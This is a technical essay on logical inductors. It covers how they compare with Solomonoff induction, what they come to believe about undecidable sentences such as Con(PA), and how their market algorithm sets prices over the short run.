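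The proof of domination uses another team of traders. The kth trader buys shares in "the string begins with σ" when they cost less than 1/(2k + 2) of its current estimate of M(σ). If M gave the true chances, every dollar would buy shares worth at least 2k + 2 dollars on average. If P∞ didn't dominate M, the trader would keep finding shares at such prices until the average payoff of its shares reached k + 1 dollars, at a cost of at most one dollar. The shares would then pay at least k + 1 dollars in some world, since an average can't exceed the highest value. The deductive process never rules that world out, because it never reveals the bits.

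Domination limits how badly the reasoner can predict. We can turn P∞ into a predictor by conditioning it on the bits seen so far. Log loss measures a prediction by the credence p that it gave to the bit that actually came next, and equals −log₂ p. A credence of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit of loss, and 1/1,024 costs ten. By the chain rule, the losses on successive bits add up to −log₂ P∞(σ). The excess over M's loss is

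log₂ (M(σ) / P∞(σ)) ≤ −log₂ C.

If C is 2⁻³⁰, the predictor's total loss exceeds M's by at most 30 bits on any string, whatever its length. Over a million predictions, the excess averages at most 0.00003 bits per prediction.

Suppose a 40-bit program prints an endless run of 1s. M then loses at most 40 bits on that run, so P∞ loses at most 70. P∞ loses at least one bit each time its credence that the next bit is a 1 is 1/2 or lower, so this can happen at most 70 times. The backward reasoner, who grows more confident of a 0 with every 1 it sees, loses about 25 bits on the first ten 1s and about 531 on the first hundred, and its loss grows without limit.

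### Where the logical inductor does better

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that M does not dominate P∞. For any constant, however large, P∞ assigns some string a credence greater than that constant times its weight under M.

Their proof uses a condition on the hidden string, based on a numbered list of all programs, each run on the input 0. If program n halts and outputs 0 or 1, the nth bit must equal that output. Otherwise the nth bit can be either. A program can list these requirements as it finds programs that halt, so uniform non-dogmatism guarantees a positive credence that the string meets them all.

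No program can compute a string that does. If one could, we could write a program that looked up its own bit in the string and output the opposite. M gives the set of all such strings a weight of 0. If the weight were positive, we could compute one of them by taking weighted majority votes among the strings to which M gives more weight.

Every string that meets the condition is therefore infinitely complex, although the condition is simple to state. Likewise, P∞ gives positive credence to the claim that all the axioms of Peano arithmetic hold, but M gives it 0 if we encode sentences as bits. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to explain why conditioning M on one more axiom each day doesn't give good credences about arithmetic.

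P∞ is harder to calculate than M. A program can approximate M from below, with estimates that never decrease. A program can compute a logical inductor's prices for each day, and these converge to P∞. But the prices can rise or fall as they converge, and there is no general way to tell how close they are.

P∞ itself can't be computable, by an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. As Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, we can defeat any computable predictor by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a credence of 1/2 or less. A program can generate the resulting string, but the predictor loses at least one bit at each step, so its total loss is infinite. P∞ has a finite total loss on every string that a program can generate, so it can't be one of these predictors.

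### The same record, opposite predictions

Two predictors can both dominate M and still disagree about the next bit after any given record. Suppose P dominates M and, after ten 1s, gives a credence of 0.99 to another 1. Let Q be the same as P, except that Q's credence is 1/99 of P's in every string that begins with eleven 1s, and 99 times P's in every string that begins with ten 1s and a 0.

Q obeys the laws of probability, but after ten 1s its credence in another 1 is only 0.01. No credence has fallen by more than a factor of 99, so Q also dominates M, with a constant 99 times smaller. If P's limit on excess loss was 30 bits, Q's limit is less than 37 bits. The same construction works after a million 1s and raises the limit by the same amount.

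In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) accept that for a short record we can choose a machine that predicts any continuation we like. But they hold that predictions stop depending on the machine as the record grows, and they suggest starting the record with everything science already knows.

This reply is partly right. If we fix two predictors that dominate M and then draw the bits from any computable source, both predictors will almost certainly converge to the true chances, and so to each other. But if we first fix any finite record, even one of all scientific knowledge, we can still find two such predictors that disagree about what comes next.

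The convergence also has exceptions. Because the credences that any two of Solomonoff's predictors assign to a string never differ by more than a fixed factor, Sterkenburg's 2016 paper inferred that their predictions converge. Sterkenburg's later chapter corrects this. For every pair of predictors, there are infinitely long strings on which their predictions never converge.

### Has Solomonoff justified the razor?

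Rathmanner and Hutter think that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense that classical logic solved the problem of deductive reasoning. His theory gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight, following Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations. It also gives simpler hypotheses more weight, in line with Ockham's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter call the resulting prior "completely objective". *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also describes Solomonoff's theory as a formal version of Ockham's razor.

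Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument for Occam's razor in two steps. First, Solomonoff's predictors favour continuations that make the data easier to compress. Second, their predictions converge to the true chances whenever the source of the data is effective, meaning that a program can approximate its probabilities from below. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to lead to the truth.

Sterkenburg answers with a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. The predictors we get by feeding coin tosses to universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that use effective weights and give every effective hypothesis positive weight. We can therefore describe these predictors without mentioning program length. The first step then becomes that the predictors assume an effective source, and the second that they succeed if the source is effective. Any Bayesian mixture succeeds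 in this sense when it includes the true hypothesis.

The weights in such a mixture don't have to favour simplicity. A mixture could give a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis with a million-bit program and only 2⁻⁶⁰ to one with a ten-bit program. If the simple hypothesis were true, the mixture would still lose at most 60 bits more than someone who had known it from the start.

In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg concludes that domination makes the predictors reliable, and that it is unclear what Ockham's razor adds. We can replace the coin tosses with many other computable random sources and get the same class of predictors. Short programs need not be the most probable inputs under those sources, so probability is no longer tied to program length.

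Every mixture learns fastest when the truth is a hypothesis to which it gave a high weight. Solomonoff's method gives simple hypotheses high weights, so it learns simple truths faster. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the method's total error is at most proportional to the complexity of the true hypothesis. A defender of the razor could cite this as an advantage, but a mixture that gave high weights to complicated hypotheses would learn those faster instead. Weighting by simplicity is an advantage only if the world tends to be simple, which is an assumption.

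In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) does think that another argument can justify a preference for simplicity. He considers a learner that sorts examples into two categories, such as photographs with and without a sea bass. The learner sees labelled examples and then chooses a rule from a class of rules. If the class is so flexible that some rule in it fits every possible labelling of the examples, a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will do well on new ones. With a less flexible class and enough examples, the error on the examples is probably close to the expected error on new ones for every rule in the class. A learner who wants this guarantee therefore has a reason to accept a worse fit from a simpler class, even if the truth is not simple.

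This argument doesn't support the Occam bounds, because it concerns the flexibility of a class of rules, not the length of any one rule's program. A class that contains only one rule is as inflexible as a class can be, even if that rule's program is a million bits long. The argument also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed source, which a logical inductor's guarantees don't require.

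### What the traders' budgets show

The proof of the Occam bounds supports Sterkenburg's reading, because it doesn't depend on simplicity either. The traders need a positive budget for each sentence, a total of at most a dollar, and a program that can approximate the budgets from below. Many other divisions of the dollar meet these conditions. For example, we could list all the sentences in any computable order and set aside 1/(n(n + 1)) dollars for the nth. These budgets add up to a dollar, and the same proof gives the nth sentence a minimum credence of some constant times 1/(n(n + 1)). If we put a thousand convoluted sentences at the start of the list, they would get higher minimums than the simpler sentences after them.

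A logical inductor satisfies all these bounds, each with its own constant. Program length is special only because the budgets based on it are at least some fixed fraction of the budgets in any other division of this kind, so the Occam bounds imply all the others. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable because of the same kind of domination.

Domination requires the reasoner to keep some credence in every pattern that a program can produce, so the reasoner must rank a string of a thousand 1s above almost all patternless strings of that length. But domination doesn't settle the choice between two particular patterns, which is what people usually want the razor for. Suppose the first 999 bits are all 1s. "Every bit is a 1" and "every bit is a 1 until the thousandth, which is a 0" fit these bits equally well, and a reasoner that dominates M may be 99 percent sure of the second.

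The reasoner can't keep making this mistake forever. If the next bit is another 1, it loses about 6.6 bits. It may then become 99 percent sure that the change will come at the two-thousandth bit, and lose another 6.6 bits if the change doesn't come. If its total loss on an endless run of 1s can't exceed 70 bits, it can make this mistake at most ten times.

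## What may it believe about sentences that are never settled?

A reasoner who keeps guessing the next bit wrongly loses something each time a bit appears, so it can't do this forever. No such losses correct its credence in an independent sentence, because neither the sentence nor its negation will ever have a proof. The standard example is Con(PA), which states that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. PA can't refute Con(PA) either. Almost every mathematician believes Con(PA), but some logical inductors over PA have credences in it that converge to 1/100.

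### A trader with a target price

Sam Eisenstat proved this as part of a more general theorem about universal inductors. A universal inductor is a logical inductor over infinite strings of bits that never learns any of the bits, so every string stays plausible forever. Its prices obey the laws of probability every day, whereas an ordinary logical inductor's prices need to obey them only in the limit.

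A universal inductor can serve as an inductor for any theory. For example, we can let the bits stand for sentences of arithmetic and condition each day's prices on more theorems of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor is conditioned in this way on an efficiently computable list of sentences consistent with its theory, the result is a logical inductor over the enlarged theory.

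Suppose we divide the possible strings into finitely many cells, so that a fixed finite number of bits shows which cell a string is in, and give the cells positive rational weights that add up to 1. By Eisenstat's theorem, some universal inductor has exactly these weights as its limiting credences. For example, we can divide the strings by their first two bits and choose 0.97 for 00 and 0.01 for each of 01, 10 and 11. So for any probability measure and any finite set of questions that a fixed finite number of bits can answer, some universal inductor has limiting credences as close as we like to the measure's probabilities. In other words, the limits of universal inductors are dense in the topology of weak convergence.

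The proof modifies the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, which limits the stake of each trader in its pool so that the whole pool can never be down more than 2 dollars in any plausible world. The algorithm also chooses prices at which the combined orders can never gain more than a dollar in total. Eisenstat adds a trader called Vice and doesn't limit its stake. Each day, for each cell, Vice trades a fraction of a share equal to the difference between the target weight and the current price, buying if the price is too low and selling if it is too high.

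The argument also works directly for an inductor over PA. Vice then needs to trade only shares in Con(PA), with a target of 1/100:

| Price of Con(PA) | Vice's order | Gain if Con(PA) is true | Gain if it is false | Average, weighted 1/100 and 99/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | sell 0.49 | −0.2450 | +0.2450 | +0.2401 |
| 0.10 | sell 0.09 | −0.0810 | +0.0090 | +0.0081 |
| 0.02 | sell 0.01 | −0.0098 | +0.0002 | +0.0001 |
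| 0.01 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00 | buy 0.01 | +0.0100 | 0 | +0.0001 |

The last column is always the square of the gap between the price and the target. It is never negative, so the weighted average of Vice's net worth never falls.

The combined orders gain at most a dollar, and the other traders are never more than 2 dollars down, so Vice is never more than 3 dollars up in any plausible world. This forces the price towards the target of one cent. Every day that the price is more than 10 cents from the target adds over a cent to Vice's average, and the average can't exceed 3 dollars, so there are at most 300 such days. By the same reasoning, the price is more than one cent from the target on at most 30,000 days.

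Vice's losses are bounded too. Its average never falls below 0, and Vice gains at most 3 dollars if Con(PA) is false, so it can lose at most 99 × 3 = 297 dollars if Con(PA) is true.

This bound shows that the new market is still a logical inductor, because an efficient trader can profit at Vice's expense only up to a fixed amount. Suppose the pool carries out a trader's orders at a thousandth of full size. The trader can then gain at most 300 dollars: 297 from Vice, 2 from the rest of the pool and 1 from the market. At full size it could gain at most 300,000 dollars, which is finite, so it doesn't exploit the market.

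Vice has more control over prices than the traders behind the Occam bounds, who could each lose only a dollar. It can hold a price at an exact target, and a more extreme target requires a bigger budget. With a target of one in a million, it could lose about 3 million dollars.

As far as Eisenstat knew, this was the first logical inductor for which anyone could state the limiting credence in a particular independent sentence. The value 1/100 is arbitrary, and a target of 99/100 gives an equally unexploitable logical inductor.

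### Believing every instance but not the rule

The inductor that gives Con(PA) a credence of 1/100 still trusts PA in practice. Consider the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has m or fewer symbols", and call it Con(PA, m). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every computable function f,

Pₙ(Con(PA, f(n))) → 1 as n → ∞.

The function f can grow at least as fast as the Ackermann function. PA can prove each of these sentences by checking the finitely many proofs of the given length. A program can also write each sentence quickly, because it can name f(n) without calculating it. The result is therefore a case of provability induction and holds for every logical inductor over PA.

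We can restate these beliefs in terms of a program that checks all the proofs in PA in turn and halts if it finds a contradiction. The inductor's credence that the program will eventually halt converges to 99 percent. But for any computable f, its credence on day n that the program will halt within f(n) steps converges to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this convergence to 0 holds for every program that never halts.

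"Logical Induction" acknowledges that trust in finite consistency is unimpressive by itself, since a reasoner could achieve it by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to recognize inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is consistent goes to 0 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found it by then.

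A reasoner can believe each Con(PA, m) and doubt Con(PA) without contradiction. PA together with the negation of Con(PA) is a consistent theory, so some mathematical structure satisfies all of it. This structure contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by "nonstandard" numbers that are larger than all of them. It also contains something that meets PA's definition of a proof of a contradiction, but its length is a nonstandard number, so nobody could ever write it down. In this structure, Con(PA, m) is true for every ordinary number m, and Con(PA) is false.

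No theorem of PA rules out these structures, so the deductive process never provides evidence against them. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) cites a 1964 result of Gaifman's that any coherent set of credences is a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways to extend the theory. The inductor's credence therefore means that 99 percent of the weight is on extensions in which PA has a nonstandard proof of a contradiction.

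Gaifman's requirement for generalizing from cases to a rule, which logicians call Gaifman's condition, forbids this. For any property ψ of numbers, it requires that

P(every x has ψ) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, 2, …, n all have ψ).

If ψ(x) is "no proof of a contradiction has x or fewer symbols", the left side for this inductor is 1/100 and the right side is 1. Every logical inductor over PA breaks Gaifman's condition, with or without Vice in the market, because non-dogmatism keeps its limiting credence in Con(PA) below 1. Eisenstat's theorem shows that logical inductors can break the condition by almost as much as we like.

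The Collatz conjecture states that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. People tend to become more confident in the conjecture when they learn that it holds for every number up to some huge limit. The LessWrong post *How much is known about the "inference rules" of logical induction?* is about whether a logical inductor's credence in a general claim would approach 1 as confirmed cases accumulated. It would not if PA could neither prove nor refute the claim. Each true case would have a proof, so the inductor's credence in that case would approach 1, but non-dogmatism would keep its limiting credence in the general claim below 1.

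However, a universal inductor can generalize about hidden bits. By uniform non-dogmatism, its limiting credence in an endless run of 1s is above 0. That run is the only string that begins with n ones for every n, so the inductor's limiting credence in it, given that the first n bits are 1s, approaches 1 as n grows. In arithmetic, by contrast, a structure can satisfy every numerical instance of a general claim without satisfying the claim itself.

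### A reasoner that doubts its own limit

Doubt about Con(PA) can spread to other beliefs. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, modifies the usual algorithm to set every price to 0 forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, this never happens, and the prices are the same as in the unmodified algorithm.

PA can't prove that the instruction never takes effect. It can prove only that the price of a tautology, such as "A or not A", converges to 1 if PA is consistent and to 0 if PA is inconsistent. The inductor's expectation of its own limiting price for the tautology therefore converges to its credence in Con(PA). If that credence is 1/100, the inductor prices the tautology at almost a dollar, but its expectation of the limiting price is about one cent.

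This strange expectation applies only to the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence on an efficient list approaches the price it expects to post on a later day f(n), for any suitable computable f. The inductor therefore expects the tautology's price to be almost a dollar on any later day that a program can specify. A commenter on Garrabrant's post sketches a proof that assuming Con(PA), or its negation, barely changes the prices the inductor expects on such days. If the sketch is right, a bad credence in Con(PA) has little effect on what the reasoner expects to believe at any particular time.

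### Could another reasoner close the gap?

The doubt about Con(PA) comes from non-dogmatism, which follows from the decision to count gains that a trader makes in only some plausible worlds, in this case those with nonstandard proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues see an advantage in keeping these worlds open, because someone may want to condition the inductor on any sentence consistent with PA, including the negation of Con(PA), and still have a logical inductor.

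We could instead require Gaifman's condition. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) uses it to ensure that evidence can confirm universal hypotheses. It is also a natural condition. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that it follows from coherence if every possible world contains the same objects and each object has a name in the language. "All swans are white" then means that the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on.

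But Gaifman's condition is extremely demanding for arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that a reasoner whose credences are coherent over PA and satisfy the condition must give credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

The proof works up from simple sentences to complicated ones. PA can settle any claim that takes only a finite calculation, such as "17 is prime", so coherence alone gives these claims the right credences. The next step covers claims that every number passes a particular finite check. If such a claim is true, all the credences on the right side of Gaifman's condition are 1, so the claim gets a credence of 1. If it is false, those credences are 0 from the first counterexample onwards, so the claim gets a credence of 0. The same reasoning then works for claims of the form "for every x there is a y", and for any longer series of "every" and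 "some".

No program can produce credences like these, even in the limit. Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a program's outputs converged to these credences, we could write such a formula by describing the program.

If we drop Gaifman's condition, a program can approach coherent credences in the limit. Mercier and colleagues build an example by going through the sentences in order and accepting each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it. A program can't always tell whether a refutation exists, but it can guess that there isn't one and revise its later choices if one turns up. Each guess eventually stops changing. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and the others 0, and a mixture of several such lists gives credences in between.

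They also prove that we can't do better than this kind of convergence, because no program can approach coherent credences over PA with estimates that only ever rise, or only ever fall. We could use such a program to compute a complete and consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

Mercier and colleagues think credences that a program can compute only in the limit are almost useless, because we never know how close the current estimate is. This criticism applies to a logical inductor's P∞, but less to its daily prices, which a program can compute exactly. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic, and a logical inductor seems to be at least a partial answer.

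### The result of Sawin and Demski

Gaifman's condition covers every general claim in arithmetic, so a natural compromise is to apply it only to the simplest ones. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some check that a program can complete. Con(PA) is a Π₁ sentence, because a program can check whether any particular proof ends in a contradiction. We can easily get every Π₁ sentence right in the limit by pricing each one at a dollar until a counterexample appears and then dropping the price to 0.

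In 2013, at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a theorem about Π₂ sentences. These state that for every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes a check. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" means that for every x there is a prime y greater than x. They proved that if a computable sequence of credences converges to 1 on every true Π₁ sentence and meets some weak coherence conditions, then there are short, true Π₂ sentences on which it converges to arbitrarily low values. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes the theorem.

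A sentence about its own price shows how this can happen. Let φ be the sentence "for every k, the price of φ falls below 1/k of a dollar on infinitely many days". φ is Π₂ because it means that for every k and every day m, there is a later day when the price is below 1/k.

Suppose φ is false. Then for some k and m, the price of φ is at least 1/k on every day after m. That is a true Π₁ sentence, so the reasoner's credence in it converges to 1. But it implies that φ is false, so even weak coherence requires the credence in φ to converge to 0, which is impossible if the price never again falls below 1/k. So φ must be true, and its price converges to 0, which means the reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false.

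This reasoner violates non-dogmatism, because PA can't refute a true sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a conflict between four requirements: computable approximation, non-dogmatism, a weak form of coherence, and certainty in the limit about every true Π₁ sentence. They add that if we require full coherence in the limit, we can't have both computable approximation and certainty about all true Π₁ sentences, even if we give up non-dogmatism.

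So no computable reasoner can avoid the problem by being cleverer. Anyone who thinks a credence of 1/100 in Con(PA) is absurd can fix that one case by adding Con(PA) to the theory as an axiom. But the enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either, so Vice can choose the credence in the new consistency statement instead.

### How far the freedom goes

Coherence restricts credences in related sentences. PA can prove that if the set theory ZFC is consistent, then so is PA. A logical inductor's limiting credence in the consistency of ZFC therefore can't exceed its credence in Con(PA). This leaves three possible cells, assuming that ZFC is in fact consistent, and a version of Vice could give them these weights:

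| | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both theories are consistent | 1/1,000 |
| PA is consistent and ZFC is not | 9/1,000 |
| Neither is consistent | 990/1,000 |

Non-dogmatism requires all three weights to be above 0. Apart from that, any positive rational numbers that add up to 1 would do.

Eisenstat's first theorem concerns only finitely many cells. His second shows that there is less freedom when we compare credences in every event, including those that involve infinitely many bits. The total variation distance between two probability measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Eisenstat proved that the limits of universal inductors are not dense under this distance, so some measures have no universal inductor's limit near them.

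One such measure describes a reasoner who is certain that the hidden string is W, an infinite string that no program can compute even in the limit. By the first theorem, some universal inductor has a limiting credence of 0.999 that the hidden string begins with the first thousand bits of W, and another has the same credence for the first million. But every universal inductor gives the complete string a limiting credence of 0, so the distance between its limiting beliefs and this measure is 1, the maximum.

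Suppose instead that a universal inductor's limiting credence in W were above 0. If we conditioned on a long enough beginning of W, the credence in W would rise above 1/2. We could then find any later bit of W by checking which value had a credence above 1/2. A program can approach the inductor's limiting credences, so a program could also compute W in the limit, which contradicts the choice of W.

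There are also only countably many logical inductors, because the definition requires a program that computes the prices and there are only countably many programs. A limiting credence in Con(PA) can be any rational number strictly between 0 and 1, but most irrational numbers are not the limiting credence of any logical inductor.

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers a question from Eisenstat by showing that the average of two unexploitable inductors can be exploitable. Suppose the nth sentence on a list states that a certain inductor's price for that same sentence is below 50 cents on day n. That inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents. A second inductor, built to resist traders with much more computing time, can compute the first one's prices, so its own prices for the sentences approach 0 or 100 cents. An equal average of the two is close to 25 cents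 when the sentence is false and 75 cents when it is true. A trader can sell at 25 and buy at 75, making about 25 cents each time.

In the discussion of that result, a commenter points out that the set of limiting credences isn't closed under averaging either, because two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages and there are only countably many limits. The commenter leaves open whether averages with rational weights are always limits of logical inductors.

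### When there may be no right answer

For Π₁ sentences, the freedom clearly allows mistakes. If a Π₁ sentence is false, some ordinary number fails the check, and PA can prove this by carrying out the calculation. So any Π₁ sentence that PA can't refute is true. An outsider who knew that an inductor's limiting credence in a Π₁ sentence was 1/100 could conclude that the sentence was true, since the limiting credence would be 0 if PA could refute it. The inductor can't apply this argument to itself, because on any day it has only that day's prices, and a refutation might still be found later.

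This reasoning assumes that "number" means a number we could reach by counting up from 0. Almost everyone accepts that sentences about these numbers are either true or false, even if they aren't sure which. For example, people who doubt that ZFC is consistent will usually still agree that it either contains a contradiction or doesn't.

The continuum hypothesis is more controversial. It states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that if ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute nor prove the hypothesis. No calculation could turn up a counterexample, so the argument about Π₁ sentences doesn't apply. Some set theorists think the hypothesis still has a definite truth value, which better axioms might reveal. Others think there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that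 the hypothesis is true in some and false in others.

Vice could hold the price of the continuum hypothesis at 1 cent or at 99 cents over ZFC. If the hypothesis has a definite truth value, at least one of these prices is badly wrong, just as a price of 1 cent is for Con(PA). If it doesn't, there is no fact that would make either price wrong.

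## What may an unexploitable reasoner believe in the short run?

Once the deductive process settles a sentence, a logical inductor's price for it must converge to $1 if the sentence is proved and $0 if it is disproved. The logical induction criterion sets no deadline for this, so in the meantime the reasoner can post any prices, even for sentences whose proofs it has already seen.

### A million days of nonsense

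A reasoner can set every price to 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. On that day a trader can get a share in a sentence and a share in its negation for free, and one of the two will be worth a dollar. This is a Dutch book, so on day 23 the reasoner isn't even consistent. A trader who orders a million such pairs gains a million dollars, and another trader could order more. But each trader's gain from that day is finite, and exploitation requires a single trader's gains to grow without limit over time.

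The bad patch can last much longer than a day. Suppose the deductive process reveals on day 1 that 1 + 1 = 2, but the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at nothing and "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at a dollar for the first million days. A trader buys one share in the first sentence and sells one in the second every day:

| Day | Price of 1 + 1 = 2 | Price of 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | Trader's total winnings, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
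| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000,001 | 1 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 2,000,000 |

The proof has to cover traders that use old prices. A trader might use the day 1 price to calculate every order, so a nonsensical price that day could change its orders forever. Suppose this trader exploits one market, and a second market differs from the first on only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues build a new trader for the second market by writing the first market's early prices into the old trader's program as constants. Once the two markets agree, the two traders place identical orders, so their net worths never differ by more than a fixed sum. The new trader therefore exploits the second market.

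Any finite record of prices, wise or foolish, can therefore belong to an unexploitable reasoner or an exploitable one, depending on how it continues. If a logical inductor's prices follow, the whole sequence meets the criterion. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever after, the sequence fails. The constant reasoner in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by contrast, fails even if it prices every theorem correctly from the start.

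### How the algorithm sets its prices

A logical inductor doesn't have to begin with nonsense. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives some idea of how well such an inductor can do early on.

The algorithm starts with a list of traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off when it exceeds the number of steps the polynomial allows. Every efficient trader therefore appears on the list. The kth trader starts trading on day k, so on day 23 the prices reflect at most the first 23 traders.

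Each trader comes in copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with a budget of b dollars places the trader's usual orders, but shrinks any order that could bring its total losses above b dollars in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to place every order in full.

The algorithm multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), then adds up all the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues call the combined trader a trading firm. The most it can ever be down is

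Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × b = 2 dollars.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's order on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm's total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

Such prices exist because any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed (Brouwer's fixed point theorem). Here each point of the cube is a list of prices. The map adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. If the map leaves a list of prices unchanged, the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't gain. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until one is close enough.

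No efficient trader can exploit these prices. If one did, one of its copies would make unlimited gains. The rest of the firm can lose at most 2 dollars, so the firm's gains would be unlimited too, but the firm never gains a full dollar.

### What one trader can win

The same figures limit each trader's winnings. Suppose the kth trader's copy with budget b has gained G dollars at full size. It contributes 2^(−k−b) × G to the firm, and the other copies lose at most 2 dollars between them. Since the firm gains less than 1 dollar,

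2^(−k−b) × G − 2 < 1, and so G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

For the 20th trader with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is 3 × 2²¹ = 6,291,456 dollars. The limit excludes anything the trader could have won in the first 19 days, when the algorithm ignores it.

How many mistakes a reasoner can make before a trader's profit reaches a given limit depends on how much the trader bets. The trader behind provability induction buys unproved theorems priced below 95 cents. If it buys one share a round and makes 5 cents each time, it may need about 126 million rounds to reach a limit of 6.3 million dollars. If it instead stakes 90 percent of its wealth each round, its wealth grows by at least 4.7 percent a round and reaches the limit after about 338 rounds.

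| Trader's place on the list | Limit on winnings, in dollars | Rounds to reach it, one share at a time | Rounds to reach it, staking 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 240 | 54 |
| 10 | 6,144 | 122,880 | 188 |
| 20 | 6,291,456 | 126 million | 338 |
| 40 | 6.6 trillion | 132 trillion | 638 |

Each further place down the list adds only about 15 rounds for the trader that reinvests. This guarantee is much better than one would expect from the limit in dollars.

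It still doesn't limit time, because a round lasts until the deductive process reveals the proof, which may take longer than any period we care about. While the trader waits, the reasoner can misprice thousands of other theorems without adding to the count.

### The list as a prior

A trader's place on the list also affects the prices directly. Suppose only the first two traders take an interest in some unsettled sentence φ, and both begin trading it on day 20. At a price of p, the first orders 0.8 − p shares and the second orders 0.2 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The copies of the first trader have a total weight of 1/2, and those of the second have 1/4. Their orders cancel when

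1/2 × (0.8 − p) + 1/4 × (0.2 − p) = 0,

which gives a price of 60 cents (the algorithm's approximation is off by much less than a cent by then). If we swap the two traders on the list, the price is 40 cents.

A Bayesian would arrive at the same 60 cents by giving credence 2/3 to a hypothesis under which φ has probability 0.8, and 1/3 to one under which it has probability 0.2. In the market, the first trader buys 0.2 shares at 60 cents and the second sells 0.4. If φ turns out true, the first gains 8 cents and the second loses 16. A copy that has lost most of its budget can place only tiny orders, so a trader that keeps losing has less and less influence on prices, much as a hypothesis loses weight in a Bayesian mixture when its predictions keep turning out badly.

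The long-run limits also match. A hypothesis with weight 2⁻ᵏ in a Bayesian mixture can beat the mixture by at most k bits of total log loss, and a trader with a budget of 1 dollar can double its money at most about k + 2.6 times.

But a trader can specialize in one kind of mistake, so the list is a prior over kinds of mistake, not over complete descriptions of the world. It determines which mistakes the reasoner corrects first.

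The criterion doesn't determine how the list is ordered. If we list programs by length, a trader with a 20-bit program comes at least a million places down, and its limit in dollars has more than 315,000 digits. Even if it reinvests, it may need nearly 16 million rounds to reach that limit. We could instead give each trader a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of its program in bits, using a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The same trader would then need about 338 rounds. Both versions of the algorithm produce logical inductors.

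### Every logical inductor as a market

The criterion doesn't require a reasoner to run this algorithm or simulate traders. But John Wentworth has argued that any unexploitable prices are the prices of some market of traders with budgets.

Suppose we have a list of unexploitable prices for each day and a single efficient trader, T, whose losses are bounded. We can add a second trader, M, that takes the other side of every order T places, so the given prices balance the market. Since T can't exploit the prices, T's winnings are limited, and so are M's losses. M can therefore trade forever with a finite budget.

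Any other prices would too, since M cancels T's orders whatever the prices are. To single out the given prices, we can have M also buy any sentence priced below its given price and sell any priced above it, like the Vice trader that held Con(PA) at one cent. M makes none of these extra trades at the given prices, so it loses no money by adding them.

With all the efficient traders in the market, M has to cover their combined winnings. M's losses could be infinite even if the traders' total budget is finite, because the limits on their winnings might grow faster along the list than their weights shrink. We can solve this by making the weights smaller, but how much smaller may depend on the prices we started with.

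Traders with unbounded losses are harder to include. Keeping such a trader within a budget requires checking its position in every plausible world, which may take more computing time than an efficient trader has. In that case, the criterion doesn't directly limit the winnings of the budgeted version. Leaving these traders out doesn't weaken the argument about exploitation, because exploitation requires bounded losses.

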